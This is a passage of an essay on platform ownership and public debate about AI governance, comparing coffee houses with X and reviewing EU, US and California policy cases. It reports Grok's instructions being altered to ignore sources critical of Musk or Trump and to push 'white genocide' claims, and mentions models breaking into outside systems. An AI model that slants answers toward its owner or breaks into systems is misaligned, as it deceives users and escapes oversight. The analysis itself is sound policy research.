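Liability would also work badly for disputed warnings about AI, because it suits settled facts better than questions experts are still arguing about. Suppose a researcher posts that a new model can help people make a dangerous pathogen, and the developer denies it. A platform that might have to pay for a false claim has a reason to remove the post before anyone knows who is right.

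### What a coffee-house keeper controlled

Coffee houses were businesses too. *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* gives a figure of 3,000 for London, which is probably too high, since William Maitland's survey of 1739 counted only 551. Even 551 gave customers plenty of choice. Keepers sold the drinks and paid for the newspapers that customers expected. They could choose the papers, refuse credit and throw out a troublesome guest.

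Coffee house keepers had to answer to the state. Brian Cowan's history *The Social Life of Coffee* (2005) describes how they needed licences from local magistrates. In December 1675 Charles II ordered the coffee houses to close, accusing them of spreading false reports. He withdrew the order less than two weeks later, but keepers had to promise to keep out seditious papers and report people who spread them. This was a form of liability for other people's speech, and it gave keepers a reason to inform on their customers.

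Around 1728, a group of coffeehouse keepers tried to control the news. In a pamphlet, *The Case of the Coffee-Men of London and Westminster*, they complained that newspapers were too numerous and too expensive. They proposed to publish their own paper, using news gathered from their customers. Newspaper proprietors ridiculed the plan, and it failed. Like today's platforms, the keepers hoped to make money from their customers' talk, but they could not stop anyone from printing or reading a rival paper.

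London's stockbrokers used to trade at Jonathan's coffee house. In 1761 about 150 of them formed a club and paid the proprietor for exclusive use of the house during part of the day. A broker they had shut out went to court and won in 1762 because Jonathan's had long been an open market. Brokers later opened their own building, which became the Stock Exchange, and charged for entry.

The Jonathan's case was about trade, so it did not give anyone a right to join a conversation. But it shows that even in the eighteenth century, a private owner could not always decide who entered. Once enough people depended on a place, a court could limit what its proprietor sold.

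### Powers that a keeper had and powers that are new

In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) distinguishes two things that platforms do. They shape communication, for example by deciding whether people use their real names, how long a post can be and what the rules forbid. They also distribute attention, by filtering the available posts down to a shortlist for each user and ranking it. Lazar's scale for a post's amplification runs from zero, when the post is on nobody's shortlist, to one, when it is at the top of everyone's.

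Lazar compares the simplest kind of amplification to a noticeboard outside a village shop. The shopkeeper helps everyone who pins up a notice, just by gathering readers in one place. A coffee house helped its guests in the same way. A platform goes further when it sends one notice to a thousand people and leaves another where nobody will look.

A coffeehouse keeper could bar people, and they knew when they had been barred. Users can likewise tell when a platform bans them, but many platforms also reduce how widely a post spreads without telling its author.

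A platform's power to rank what people say is mostly new. A coffeehouse keeper could give a famous writer the best seat, as Will's did for the poet John Dryden, but could not make the same remark loud at one table and inaudible at the next. Everyone in the room heard roughly the same conversation, so a guest could notice if the keeper shouted someone down. Platform users each see a different feed and cannot tell from it what other people's feeds contain.

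Paying to raise a post in the ranking conflicts with Habermas's criterion of disregard of status, because money then helps determine who gets heard. There are some precedents, since coffee houses displayed advertisements and the brokers at Jonathan's tried to buy the room. But an ordinary guest could not pay the keeper to have an argument repeated to strangers.

A platform owner can collect far more data than a coffeehouse keeper, who might overhear a plot or learn who owed money. The platform can record what millions of people read, how long they paused and whom they answered. The owner can use these records to sell advertising, improve the ranking or train an AI model, and can refuse to share them with researchers who want to check how the ranking works.

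Coffee houses had nothing quite like an AI system that answers users' questions. A keeper might give an opinion, but guests knew whose opinion it was and could argue with it. When users ask a platform's own chatbot whether a critic is right, the platform's owner provides both the place of debate and what many users will take as a neutral summary of the debate. The 1728 newspaper would have come closest to this, but it would have been only one of many papers.

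### The cost of leaving

Defenders of private platforms argue that unhappy users can leave. That argument worked for eighteenth-century coffee houses, where a few dozen people could agree to move and lose little by it. After Joseph Addison helped set up Button's coffee house around 1712, many of the writers who had met at Will's went there instead.

Millions of users cannot make such an agreement. Suppose an auditor has 20,000 followers on one platform and moves to another where only 2,000 of them have accounts. The auditor loses most of the audience, and the other 18,000 followers no longer hear the auditor's criticism. Each of them may also prefer the new platform but stay because the others have. Lazar makes this point about consent to a platform's rules, arguing that once a network has enough members, a person who refuses its terms mainly loses contact with the people who accepted them.

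Users can leave a platform, and the threat of their leaving probably restrains owners to some degree. Mastodon, a network of independently run sites, lets users move to a new site and keep their followers. If every platform allowed this, the argument that users can leave would be much stronger. Leaving would still not protect people who never used the platform but are subject to decisions its debates influenced.

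The difficulty of leaving a platform matters most when its owner is a party to the dispute. A coffee-house keeper had little to gain by suppressing criticism of a poem. A developer that owns a platform may lose customers if a post about a flaw in its model spreads, and may gain customers if a similar post about a competitor does. A small change in ranking would be enough to suppress a post without removing it, and its writer could easily conclude that nobody was interested.

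### X and its owner

X, formerly Twitter, is the clearest case, because AI researchers, company staff and critics argue there every day. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and his AI company, xAI, took it over in March 2025. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, then acquired xAI (Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*, 2026). The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). Its model, Grok, competes with those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

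The company that owns X is therefore a frontier developer, and Musk has unusually strong personal control over it. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in May for its planned stock market listing, states that Musk would be able to decide matters requiring shareholder approval, including the election of the board, because his Class B shares carry ten votes each.

Musk's interests conflict. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and he founded xAI the same year. He has been in litigation with OpenAI since 2024. Someone who posts about the dangers of AI on X may be helping his cause, attacking his product or criticising his competitor, and the ranking could treat these posts differently.

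#### Experiments on the feed

The best evidence that X's ranking changes opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active users in the United States to either a chronological feed or X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users more active and some of their political views more conservative. Their views changed on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine, but they did not change which party they supported.

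Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The researchers found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off, and this likely explains the difference. This weakens the argument that users can protect themselves by choosing the chronological feed, because the algorithm may already have changed whom they follow.

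Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of ranking on X without the company's cooperation. They built a browser extension that reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants who saw fewer posts expressing hostility to democratic norms or to the other party came to feel about two points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more came to feel about two points colder. The effect on each person is modest, but a platform can have it on millions of people at once.

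Neither experiment was about AI safety, and neither shows that anyone at X wanted these results. An algorithm that favours posts likely to provoke a reaction could produce them. There is less evidence that Musk has intervened personally. The newsletter Platformer reported in February 2023 that engineers had multiplied the ranking of his posts by 1,000 after one of his posts got fewer views than one by President Biden. Lazar alludes to such an episode as an apparent case of total amplification.

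Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic (2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose by about 138% after mid-July 2024, more than those of comparable accounts. But Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July, the day of an attempt on Trump's life, and both events would have attracted readers anyway. The increase could therefore reflect a change in the algorithm, a change in public interest, or both.

A researcher could test the conflict of interest over AI more directly. Many users post examples of chatbot failures, and the same failure often appears in several models. Volunteers could use a browser extension like Piccardi's to record where X placed these posts in their feeds. If posts about Grok consistently reached fewer people than equally popular posts about ChatGPT or Claude by authors with similar followings, the owner's interest would be a plausible explanation.

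#### Paying users

X openly sells visibility. It ranks replies from Premium subscribers higher and gives the largest boost to subscribers on the most expensive tier. The ranking code it published in March 2023 multiplied the score of a subscriber's post by four for followers and by two for other readers.

Suppose the system gives a critic's post a score of 30 and a company spokesman's post a score of 10. If only the spokesman subscribes, his post rises to 40 among people who follow both, and it overtakes the critic's. X has changed its ranking since 2023, so these multipliers may no longer apply. But as long as subscribers pay for prominence, payment can lift a post above one that the system would otherwise rank higher.

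Most researchers in rich countries can afford X's fee, and Musk has defended it as a way to make fake accounts expensive. But anyone with a credit card can buy the advantage, including a company that wants it for its whole staff. Selling it violates the criterion of disregard of status more clearly than anything else X does.

#### Researchers' access to data

Most of these questions would be easier to answer with data that X holds. In 2023 the company ended the free data access that many academic studies had relied on and began charging large users tens of thousands of dollars a month. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to let qualified researchers use publicly accessible data to study systemic risks, including risks to civic discourse.

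In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of this law. One was X's treatment of researchers. Its terms forbade them to collect public data themselves, for example by automated copying, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two were an inadequate archive of advertisements and the blue checkmark, which the Commission considered deceptive because anyone could buy it without a meaningful identity check. X challenged the decision in court.

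Since October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to request non-public data under the law. This could matter more for AI safety than the fine, since only internal records would show whether someone had lowered the ranking of a topic. But researchers have to study risks within the European Union, and they would need to persuade a regulator that the treatment of posts about AI models affects civic discourse there.

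#### Grok as a participant

Users of X can ask Grok to explain or check any post, and it replies in public. In February 2025, some users found that Grok's instructions included a line to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok brought up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and began to publish Grok's instructions.

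Publishing them was an improvement, because outsiders can now look for such a line. Publication does not reveal what a model learned in training, which can influence its answers just as strongly. If a user asks Grok whether a report about Grok's own safety is accurate, the user has to trust the company that the report criticises. A user who asks ChatGPT about OpenAI has the same problem, but OpenAI does not also own the platform where the report's author is trying to reply.

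### LessWrong, arXiv and GitHub

Nonprofit hosts have power too. LessWrong's moderators decide who may publish a first post, and its administrators chose the formula for counting votes. When moderators reject a person's post, they exclude that person as effectively as a company does with a ban.

This reply shows that power over a forum does not come only from the profit motive. But hosts differ in what they can gain by misusing that power. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, sells no frontier model, so it does not lose customers when someone finds a flaw in one. It does depend on donors, who have their own views about AI. Lightcone also publishes LessWrong's software, so others can use it to start a rival forum, although they cannot take LessWrong's readers with them.

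The preprint server arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, has less influence over which papers get attention. It lists new papers by subject and time of submission, and nobody can pay for a better position. Its main power is deciding which papers to accept. In October 2025, its computer science section announced that it would accept review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. It did so because moderators had received too many of these papers, which AI had made easy to write.

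The rule affects common concern because it delays some arguments more than others. A technical paper on how to test a model can appear within days, but a paper arguing that companies should not build a certain kind of model is a position paper and may have to wait months for a conference's approval. Nothing suggests that arXiv wanted to protect AI companies, but a well-meaning host with too few moderators can still narrow what people discuss. Someone who looked only at ownership would miss this.

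GitHub, the largest site for sharing computer code, belongs to Microsoft, which sells AI products and develops its own models. In March 2021 a researcher posted code there showing how to attack flaws in Microsoft's Exchange e-mail software, and GitHub took it down. Some security experts accused Microsoft of using GitHub to protect itself. GitHub replied that criminals were exploiting the flaws at the time and that its rules forbade such code.

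GitHub's explanation is plausible, since many organisations had not yet repaired their systems. But outsiders could not tell whether the removal was justified or self-interested, because the site's owner also made the faulty product. An independent host could have made the same decision and faced much less suspicion. Code is also easier to move than an audience, because anyone with a full copy of a project can upload it elsewhere with its complete history. GitHub's removal therefore made the code harder to find but could not destroy it.

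### Who may govern a platform

Lazar argues that any owner's power over debate is legitimate only if it serves the right ends, follows proper procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. He illustrates the last condition by imagining an AI ruler that distributes attention fairly and protects everyone from abuse. Even if it made no mistakes, people could still ask what gave it the right to rule.

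Lazar thinks users' consent is not enough to justify a platform's rules. People who object to the rules have no equivalent network to join. False information and harassment on a platform also harm people who never agreed to its terms. And a community should be able to decide together how its members communicate, which people don't do by each clicking "accept" separately.

Lazar is almost as wary of governments. States are the most powerful agents in the world, so citizens need places to criticise them that states do not control. An authoritarian government may also copy the powers a democracy creates to regulate speech. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports this caution because it shows that a government, like a company, can have a stake in an argument about AI.

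Lazar proposes that elected governments set a general mandate for platforms and penalise those that ignore it, but stay out of decisions about particular posts. Either independent public bodies similar to the BBC or private companies with different incentives would run the platforms. He wants the companies to face heavy fines and to stop relying on advertising that tracks users. He considers the European Union's law broadly consistent with this approach. Until such arrangements exist, a private company that tries to run its platform fairly may have provisional authority, because nobody better placed is available.

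Lazar also warns against "participation theatre". He thinks Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions about posts, has reached some good judgments. But Meta decides which questions the board may consider and how to carry out its rulings, so the company has not really given up power.

This is a better guide than Habermas's proposal for liability, because it covers what platforms promote as well as what they fail to remove. But it does not fully address X, because Lazar mainly targets the advertising business, which rewards anything that keeps people on the site. X would have a conflict of interest over AI even if it carried no advertisements, because its owner sells Grok. A mandate for platforms would also need to either bar frontier developers from owning large platforms or require an independent auditor to check regularly how the platform treats posts about the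 owner's models and competing models.

### Where the comparison with coffee houses holds and where it fails

Ownership by a business does not break the comparison. It holds on these points:

- Coffee houses and commercial platforms both provide a place for argument in order to make money.
- Both kinds of owner can exclude people and set rules of conduct.
- The state has put pressure on both to control what their customers say.
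- Outsiders can limit both, as the court did at Jonathan's and the European Commission has tried to do with X.

It fails where an owner has one of these powers or advantages:

- The owner ranks speech separately for each reader, so nobody in the discussion can see who gets heard.
- Speakers can pay to reach people who did not choose to listen to them.
- The owner holds the records that would show how it treats different speakers, and can withhold them.
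- The owner's AI system answers questions about the debate, including questions about the owner.
- Users cannot leave without losing most of their audience.
- The owner sells the product under discussion and can influence how far criticism of it spreads.

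## Whether public debate changes decisions about AI

An independent owner of a forum would remove one obstacle to debate about AI, but would not make anyone in power listen. The 1962 criteria concern how participants argue with one another and do not require anyone else to pay attention. Even if a forum met all of them and its members agreed, for good reasons, that outsiders should test a model before its release, the developer could release it anyway without replying.

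Habermas took up this problem in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992, English translation 1996), a book on law and democracy.

### How opinion reaches the people who decide

*Between Facts and Norms* describes a constitutional state as a centre surrounded by a periphery, a model Habermas took from the sociologist Bernhard Peters. Parliament, the courts and the government with its administration form the centre, and only they can make decisions that bind everyone. Campaign groups, churches, researchers and ordinary citizens argue at the periphery. Their opinions can direct what the state does only after passing through the procedures of elections, legislation and the courts, which Habermas calls sluices.

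Habermas separates influence from power. A petition with a million signatures has influence, but that influence becomes power only when a legislature debates the demand under its own rules and passes a law that officials must carry out. He insists on this step on democratic grounds, because a campaign group answers to nobody outside it and may speak for few people. Its claims should therefore have to survive objections from the representatives of everyone else.

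On most days the centre works by routine and takes little notice of the periphery. Habermas borrowed from the political scientists Roger Cobb, Jennie-Keith Ross and Marc Howard Ross three ways in which a new issue can reach the agenda:

- insiders raise the issue and settle it among themselves, without involving the public
- insiders raise it and then seek public support because they need it
- outsiders raise it and win enough public support that officials have to deal with it.

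Habermas thought insiders usually kept the initiative, but outsiders could take it when enough people sensed a crisis. His examples included nuclear power, genetic engineering and environmental threats, which scientists and campaigners turned into public issues before governments did. The risks of advanced AI have a similar history, except that some of the people who first warned of them later founded or joined the companies that build it.

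Habermas designed this model for states, but a company usually decides whether to train or release an AI system, and no election or parliamentary vote connects the public to that decision. Fraser addressed a related problem in *Transnationalizing the Public Sphere*. She argued that public opinion is effective only if it is translated into binding law and the authority that receives it can carry it out. A city council, for example, could pass a resolution on frontier models but have no means of enforcing it.

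### Weak and strong publics

Fraser's 1990 essay distinguishes weak publics, which only form opinions, from strong publics, which also make decisions. Her main example of a strong public is a sovereign parliament, whose members debate laws and then vote on them. The two terms correspond to the two sides of Habermas's sluices, and he adopted the distinction in 1992. LessWrong and nearly every other place where people debate AI safety are weak publics, as the coffee houses were.

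The distinction has only two categories, and many cases fall between them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) offers a six-level scale for how much power an authority, such as a company or a regulator, has handed over to a democratic process.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the authority, which chooses the question and interprets the answer |
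| 2 | Produces a finished decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Produces a binding decision that the authority cannot veto if it is feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met, and binds |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

On this scale, a company that consults citizens about its chatbot and then does as it likes is at level 1. Most company-sponsored forums have stayed at that level. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports Claudia Chwalisz's complaint that public input to the AI laboratories remains advisory. Even level 2 would be a large step, because the company could reject a result only publicly and through a procedure it had announced beforehand.

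Giving a public more power over decisions is not always an improvement. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an authority to a process whose participants are uninformed or unrepresentative can lock in a bad decision. If the Alignment Forum's members could veto the release of a model, they would become a strong public, and outsiders could reasonably object that nobody had elected them. Fraser saw the same problem and asked how strong publics should be accountable to weak ones. A weak public can therefore do its job without deciding anything, provided that decision-makers take account of what it says.

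### A test of influence

Uptake is a visible response by decision-makers to an argument, whether they adopt it or answer it with reasons. Habermas's model requires no more than this of any single decision, since a parliament that did whatever the last petition demanded would have stopped deliberating. But a legislator can also reply politely to an argument and ignore it, so uptake alone does not show that debate had an effect. To claim influence in a particular case, one needs evidence on four points:

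1. the argument was public while the decision was still open
2. decision-makers responded to it
3. the outcome changed in the direction of the argument
4. lobbying or prior intention does not explain the change equally well.

The last step, showing that public debate changed a decision, is the hardest because companies often say in public what their lobbyists say in private, and a politician who wanted a measure all along may welcome a public argument for it. Research on ordinary American regulation gives reason to take this problem seriously. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) found in *A Bias Towards Business?* that agencies revising proposed rules moved further towards what business commenters wanted than towards what other commenters wanted.

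Three kinds of evidence help to show that public argument, rather than another influence such as private lobbying, changed a decision. The first is timing, when a long-settled text changes within days of public criticism. The second is a revision that addresses the critics' particular objection and leaves the rest of the text alone. The third and strongest is a change opposed by those with the best private access, because their lobbying cannot have produced it.

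### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them, and developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice explains in detail how to fulfil them.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, opened the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and copyright holders' organisations. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Few rules for AI have had so many people comment on successive public drafts.

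Participants did not have equal access, however. The AI Office invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that other participants were mostly limited to large online meetings, where they could submit written questions and vote for other people's. The Commission explained that developers were the code's main addressees, and promised to give all participants the minutes of the workshops. That is a fair reason to ask developers what is technically feasible, but a poor one to give them a second hearing on which risks matter. The minutes also arrive too late for other participants to answer a claim while the chairs are listening to it.

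The code's treatment of fundamental rights is the best place to look for the influence of public debate because it changed twice. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third draft moved discrimination, along with other risks to fundamental rights, to a list that developers could choose to consider. Civil society groups protested, and Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the code neglected the public's access to reliable information. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission that the draft made assessing such risks voluntary, contrary to the law's intention.

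The final code reversed part of the change. Signatories must look for systemic risks in five areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. But only four risks always count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer that examines discrimination and concludes that it is not a systemic risk has met the code's requirement.

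Lobbying by developers could explain the retreat in the third draft, though some safety researchers also favoured a short list of severe risks that existing tests could measure. The partial reversal in the final code is harder to attribute to developers, who had little reason to want it. In Habermas's terms, the complaint seems to have passed from campaign groups at the periphery to elected members at the centre, and then to the drafters.

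The correction may also have had nothing to do with public pressure. The AI Act defines systemic risk by reference to the same five areas, so a lawyer at the Commission could have demanded the correction on legal grounds alone. The drafters' notes or the Commission's internal comments on the third draft would show which explanation is right. Without that evidence, the code supports the claim that public criticism probably contributed to one revision, but not the broader claim that the open process determined the result.

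### Ten thousand comments on the US AI Action Plan

In January 2025, President Trump ordered his staff to write a plan to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. The White House science office invited comments on the plan from 6 February to 15 March and received 10,068, which it published. The administration released the plan on 23 July. It proposed more than 90 measures to speed up AI development, build data centres and promote American AI abroad.

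This consultation was easier to enter than the European one because people could comment without an invitation or an institutional affiliation. But commenters had no draft to criticise. They submitted suggestions and could read the finished plan four months later. American agencies must normally respond to significant comments when they issue binding regulations, and a court can strike down a rule if they do not. This duty did not apply to the plan because it was a statement of policy. The administration did not explain which suggestions it had accepted or why it had rejected others.

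Readers therefore have to compare the plan with the submissions to see whose comments it reflects. Anthropic compared it with its own submission and said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected what it had written. The company had asked for government testing of models for national security risks and for much more electricity for data centres, and the plan contained measures on both. OpenAI had asked the federal government to protect developers from differing state laws. The plan partly met that request by advising federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they awarded discretionary funds.

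Such matches are weak evidence of influence, since much of a company's submission can appear in a government document mainly because the company and the government already agreed. Most of these ideas were already popular in Washington, and Congress had spent the weeks before the plan arguing about a ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Anthropic also failed on a point it cared a great deal about. It wanted stricter export controls on AI chips, but days before the plan appeared, the administration had decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again.

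Copyright is a better test because the commenters disagreed about it. Writers, artists and other individuals objected to companies training models on their work without permission, while OpenAI and Google asked the government to defend the practice. The written plan did not address the subject. In his speech on the day of its release, Trump said that nobody could expect an AI company to pay for every article or book its model learned from. This was the only visible response to the dispute, and it favoured the companies without answering the objections.

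More than 90 labour, consumer and civil rights groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" in the same week, complaining that the industry had written the official one. That charge also goes beyond the evidence, since the president had fixed the plan's purpose before the consultation began. The administration's earlier intentions explain most of the text at least as well as lobbying or public argument does. A researcher could test the charge better by coding every recommendation in the 10,068 comments, removing those the administration had already endorsed by February, and checking whether the rest were more likely to be adopted when a large company had made them.

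### The origins of California's SB 53

SB 53, the California law that protects some whistleblowers at frontier developers, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It followed a failed bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024 and which would have mandated safety testing for the most expensive models. Anthropic asked for changes in an open letter, Wiener made some of them, and the company's chief executive then told the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs (Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes the letter). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

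The exchange over SB 1047 shows that lobbying and public argument can be the same act. Anthropic's letters were open, so anyone could dispute them, and under the criterion of disregard of status, legislators should judge them by their reasons. A legislator might still have given way because Anthropic was a large employer in the state and its support could help the bill pass. Comparing how legislators treated an identical letter from a retired engineer would have helped show whether Anthropic's status mattered.

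When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom turned to a group of experts, which became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments for three weeks and issued the final version in June. It argued for a policy of "trust but verify", with more disclosure by developers, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside assessment. In July, Wiener rewrote SB 53 to include incident reports and published safety frameworks, and presented the new text as carrying out the group's recommendations. Anthropic (2025) also cited the group's work when it endorsed the bill. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, it was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53.

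The sequence suggests that the report caused the change, but the earlier bill complicates matters.

| Provision | In SB 1047 (2024) | In the working group's report (2025) | In SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Recommended | Yes, for certain employees |
| Published safety framework | Yes, with redactions | Recommended more disclosure | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Recommended | Usually within 15 days |
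| Outside assessment | Compulsory audits | Recommended | Disclosure of how developers use outside assessors |

Wiener had wanted most of these measures before the group existed. He added the whistleblower protection to SB 53 in February 2025, a few weeks before the draft report, so the report cannot have caused it. The July version of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, in keeping with the report, but the legislature dropped the requirement before the final vote. Industry groups had opposed the bill. The final law was closer to the industry's interest than to the experts' advice on the point where the two differed most clearly.

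The working group probably made a narrower bill acceptable to Governor Newsom, who had vetoed the broader one. He had chosen the group himself, so it would have been awkward for him to reject a bill based on its advice. He signed SB 53 in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic set out its procedures for assessing cyber, biological and nuclear risks and the risk of losing control of a system.

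This is modest evidence that a published argument by experts can influence a law, but not that the wider public did. The governor had picked the group's members, who in Habermas's model stood much nearer the centre than the periphery. To find out whether the public comments mattered, a researcher would have to compare the March and June versions of the report with the comments sent in between, and look for changes that no member of the group had already supported.

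### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal law on AI safety that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. Until then, only the company and those offices could discuss the text. By contrast, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had shown outsiders a discussion draft of their FRONTIER Act in June, before introducing it in July.

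Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk that met SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also have preempted (overridden) some state laws, including those on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

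Critics responded within hours, mostly on X and in newsletters. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collected the main objections:

- evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding audits
- the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer and its users, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available
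- state legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of a catastrophic risk, which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought would make such models harder to stop than under existing law
- the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules as the technology advanced.

Hashim also said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on AI systems that automate AI research. This makes the criticism more persuasive, because Hashim compared clauses instead of only attacking the company's motives.

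By 19 October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had replied in public. He called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clear that states can still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful burden of proof for the power to block a model and offered to discuss the matter further. He said the thresholds of harm came from California law, though it was "probably time" to reconsider them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces much of the reply and disputes it point by point.

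This exchange comes closer to rational-critical debate than anything in the other cases. Both sides had the same text, the critics gave reasons, and the company answered the objections separately, conceding one and defending its position on another. The timing and content of the concession also suggest that the criticism caused it. Anthropic had shown the draft to congressional offices without announcing any revision. Three days after outsiders could read it, the company promised to change the wording that had offended them.

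The main rival explanation is that Anthropic already intended to make the change. Cimino said the revision would bring the draft closer to the policy framework Anthropic had already published, and that the company had opposed weak preemption since 2024. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had not read the draft, that the team had gone beyond its task and that the preemption wording was too broad, but that the company's position had not changed (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*). Mowshowitz was unconvinced and thought the draft put the company's business interests first.

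Even if Amodei's account is entirely accurate, the critics forced the company to bring a private text into line with its public commitments, which it might not otherwise have done before Congress acted on the text. If his account is wrong, the critics achieved more, because the company gave up something it had wanted. There isn't enough evidence to tell which reading is correct, but both need the criticism to explain the timing.

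The change was limited in other ways. Cimino only promised new wording, and only on one of the main objections. The decision concerned what a company would ask of Congress, so no law changed. The critics who got an answer were lawyers, advocates and well-known writers on AI policy. Their success supports Cohen and Suzor's view that contestation gives a company a reason to respond, but it is little evidence of how the company would have treated an unknown critic with the same objection.

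The debate also depended on someone leaking the confidential draft. Otherwise, critics would probably have seen its provisions only after a member of Congress had adopted them, when its supporters would have had more reason to defend the text.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks before that leak, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control to which they agreed:

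1. monitoring of a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described it as Washington choosing industry self-regulation in response to an alarming series of safety failures.

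The public had no part in drafting the Trump AI accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to the week before, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attended a state dinner for the Chinese president. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg talked there with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and then with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September, Huang gathered support among the guests, and officials helped shape the text. Trump posted the signed accord online late that evening.

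At most, little more than a week passed between the first conversation and the signatures, and nobody outside this circle had a chance to object to a clause. This is the first route Habermas described, in which insiders raise an issue and settle it among themselves. Some guests did have a choice, since Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch but neither company signed.

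General discussion of audits cannot replace criticism of a particular text, though a defender of the accord could say that the debate had taken place earlier. Researchers had argued for external auditors for years, and companies had publicly disclosed during the summer that their models had broken into outside systems. Mascellino links those disclosures to the accord's commitment to prevent such break-ins. The signatories may well have absorbed arguments that began in public. Given a fortnight with the text, however, critics could have asked who would choose the auditors, whether their reports would be public and what would happen to a company that ignored them. Stan notes that the accord set neither penalties nor a timeline, although Reuters reported in December that the White House had since added deadlines.

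The need for speed is a better defence of signing the accord without consulting the public. After a run of incidents, a voluntary promise made within days may be more useful than a good law passed two years later, and both Zuckerberg and Amodei called the accord "a start". This argument would justify signing first and consulting the public soon afterwards, but not excluding the public from work on the standards that the companies agreed to develop together at regular meetings.

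### Which cases support a causal claim

| Case | Public argument before the decision | Response | What changed | Main rival explanation | Evidence that public argument caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, on three drafts | New drafts and some replies | Fundamental rights moved to an optional list, then partly returned | Developers' lobbying for the removal; the Act's own definition for the return | Moderate for the partial return |
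| US AI Action Plan | Yes, but with no draft to discuss | No account of what the authors accepted or rejected | Nothing traceable to a comment | The president's aims, fixed beforehand | None |
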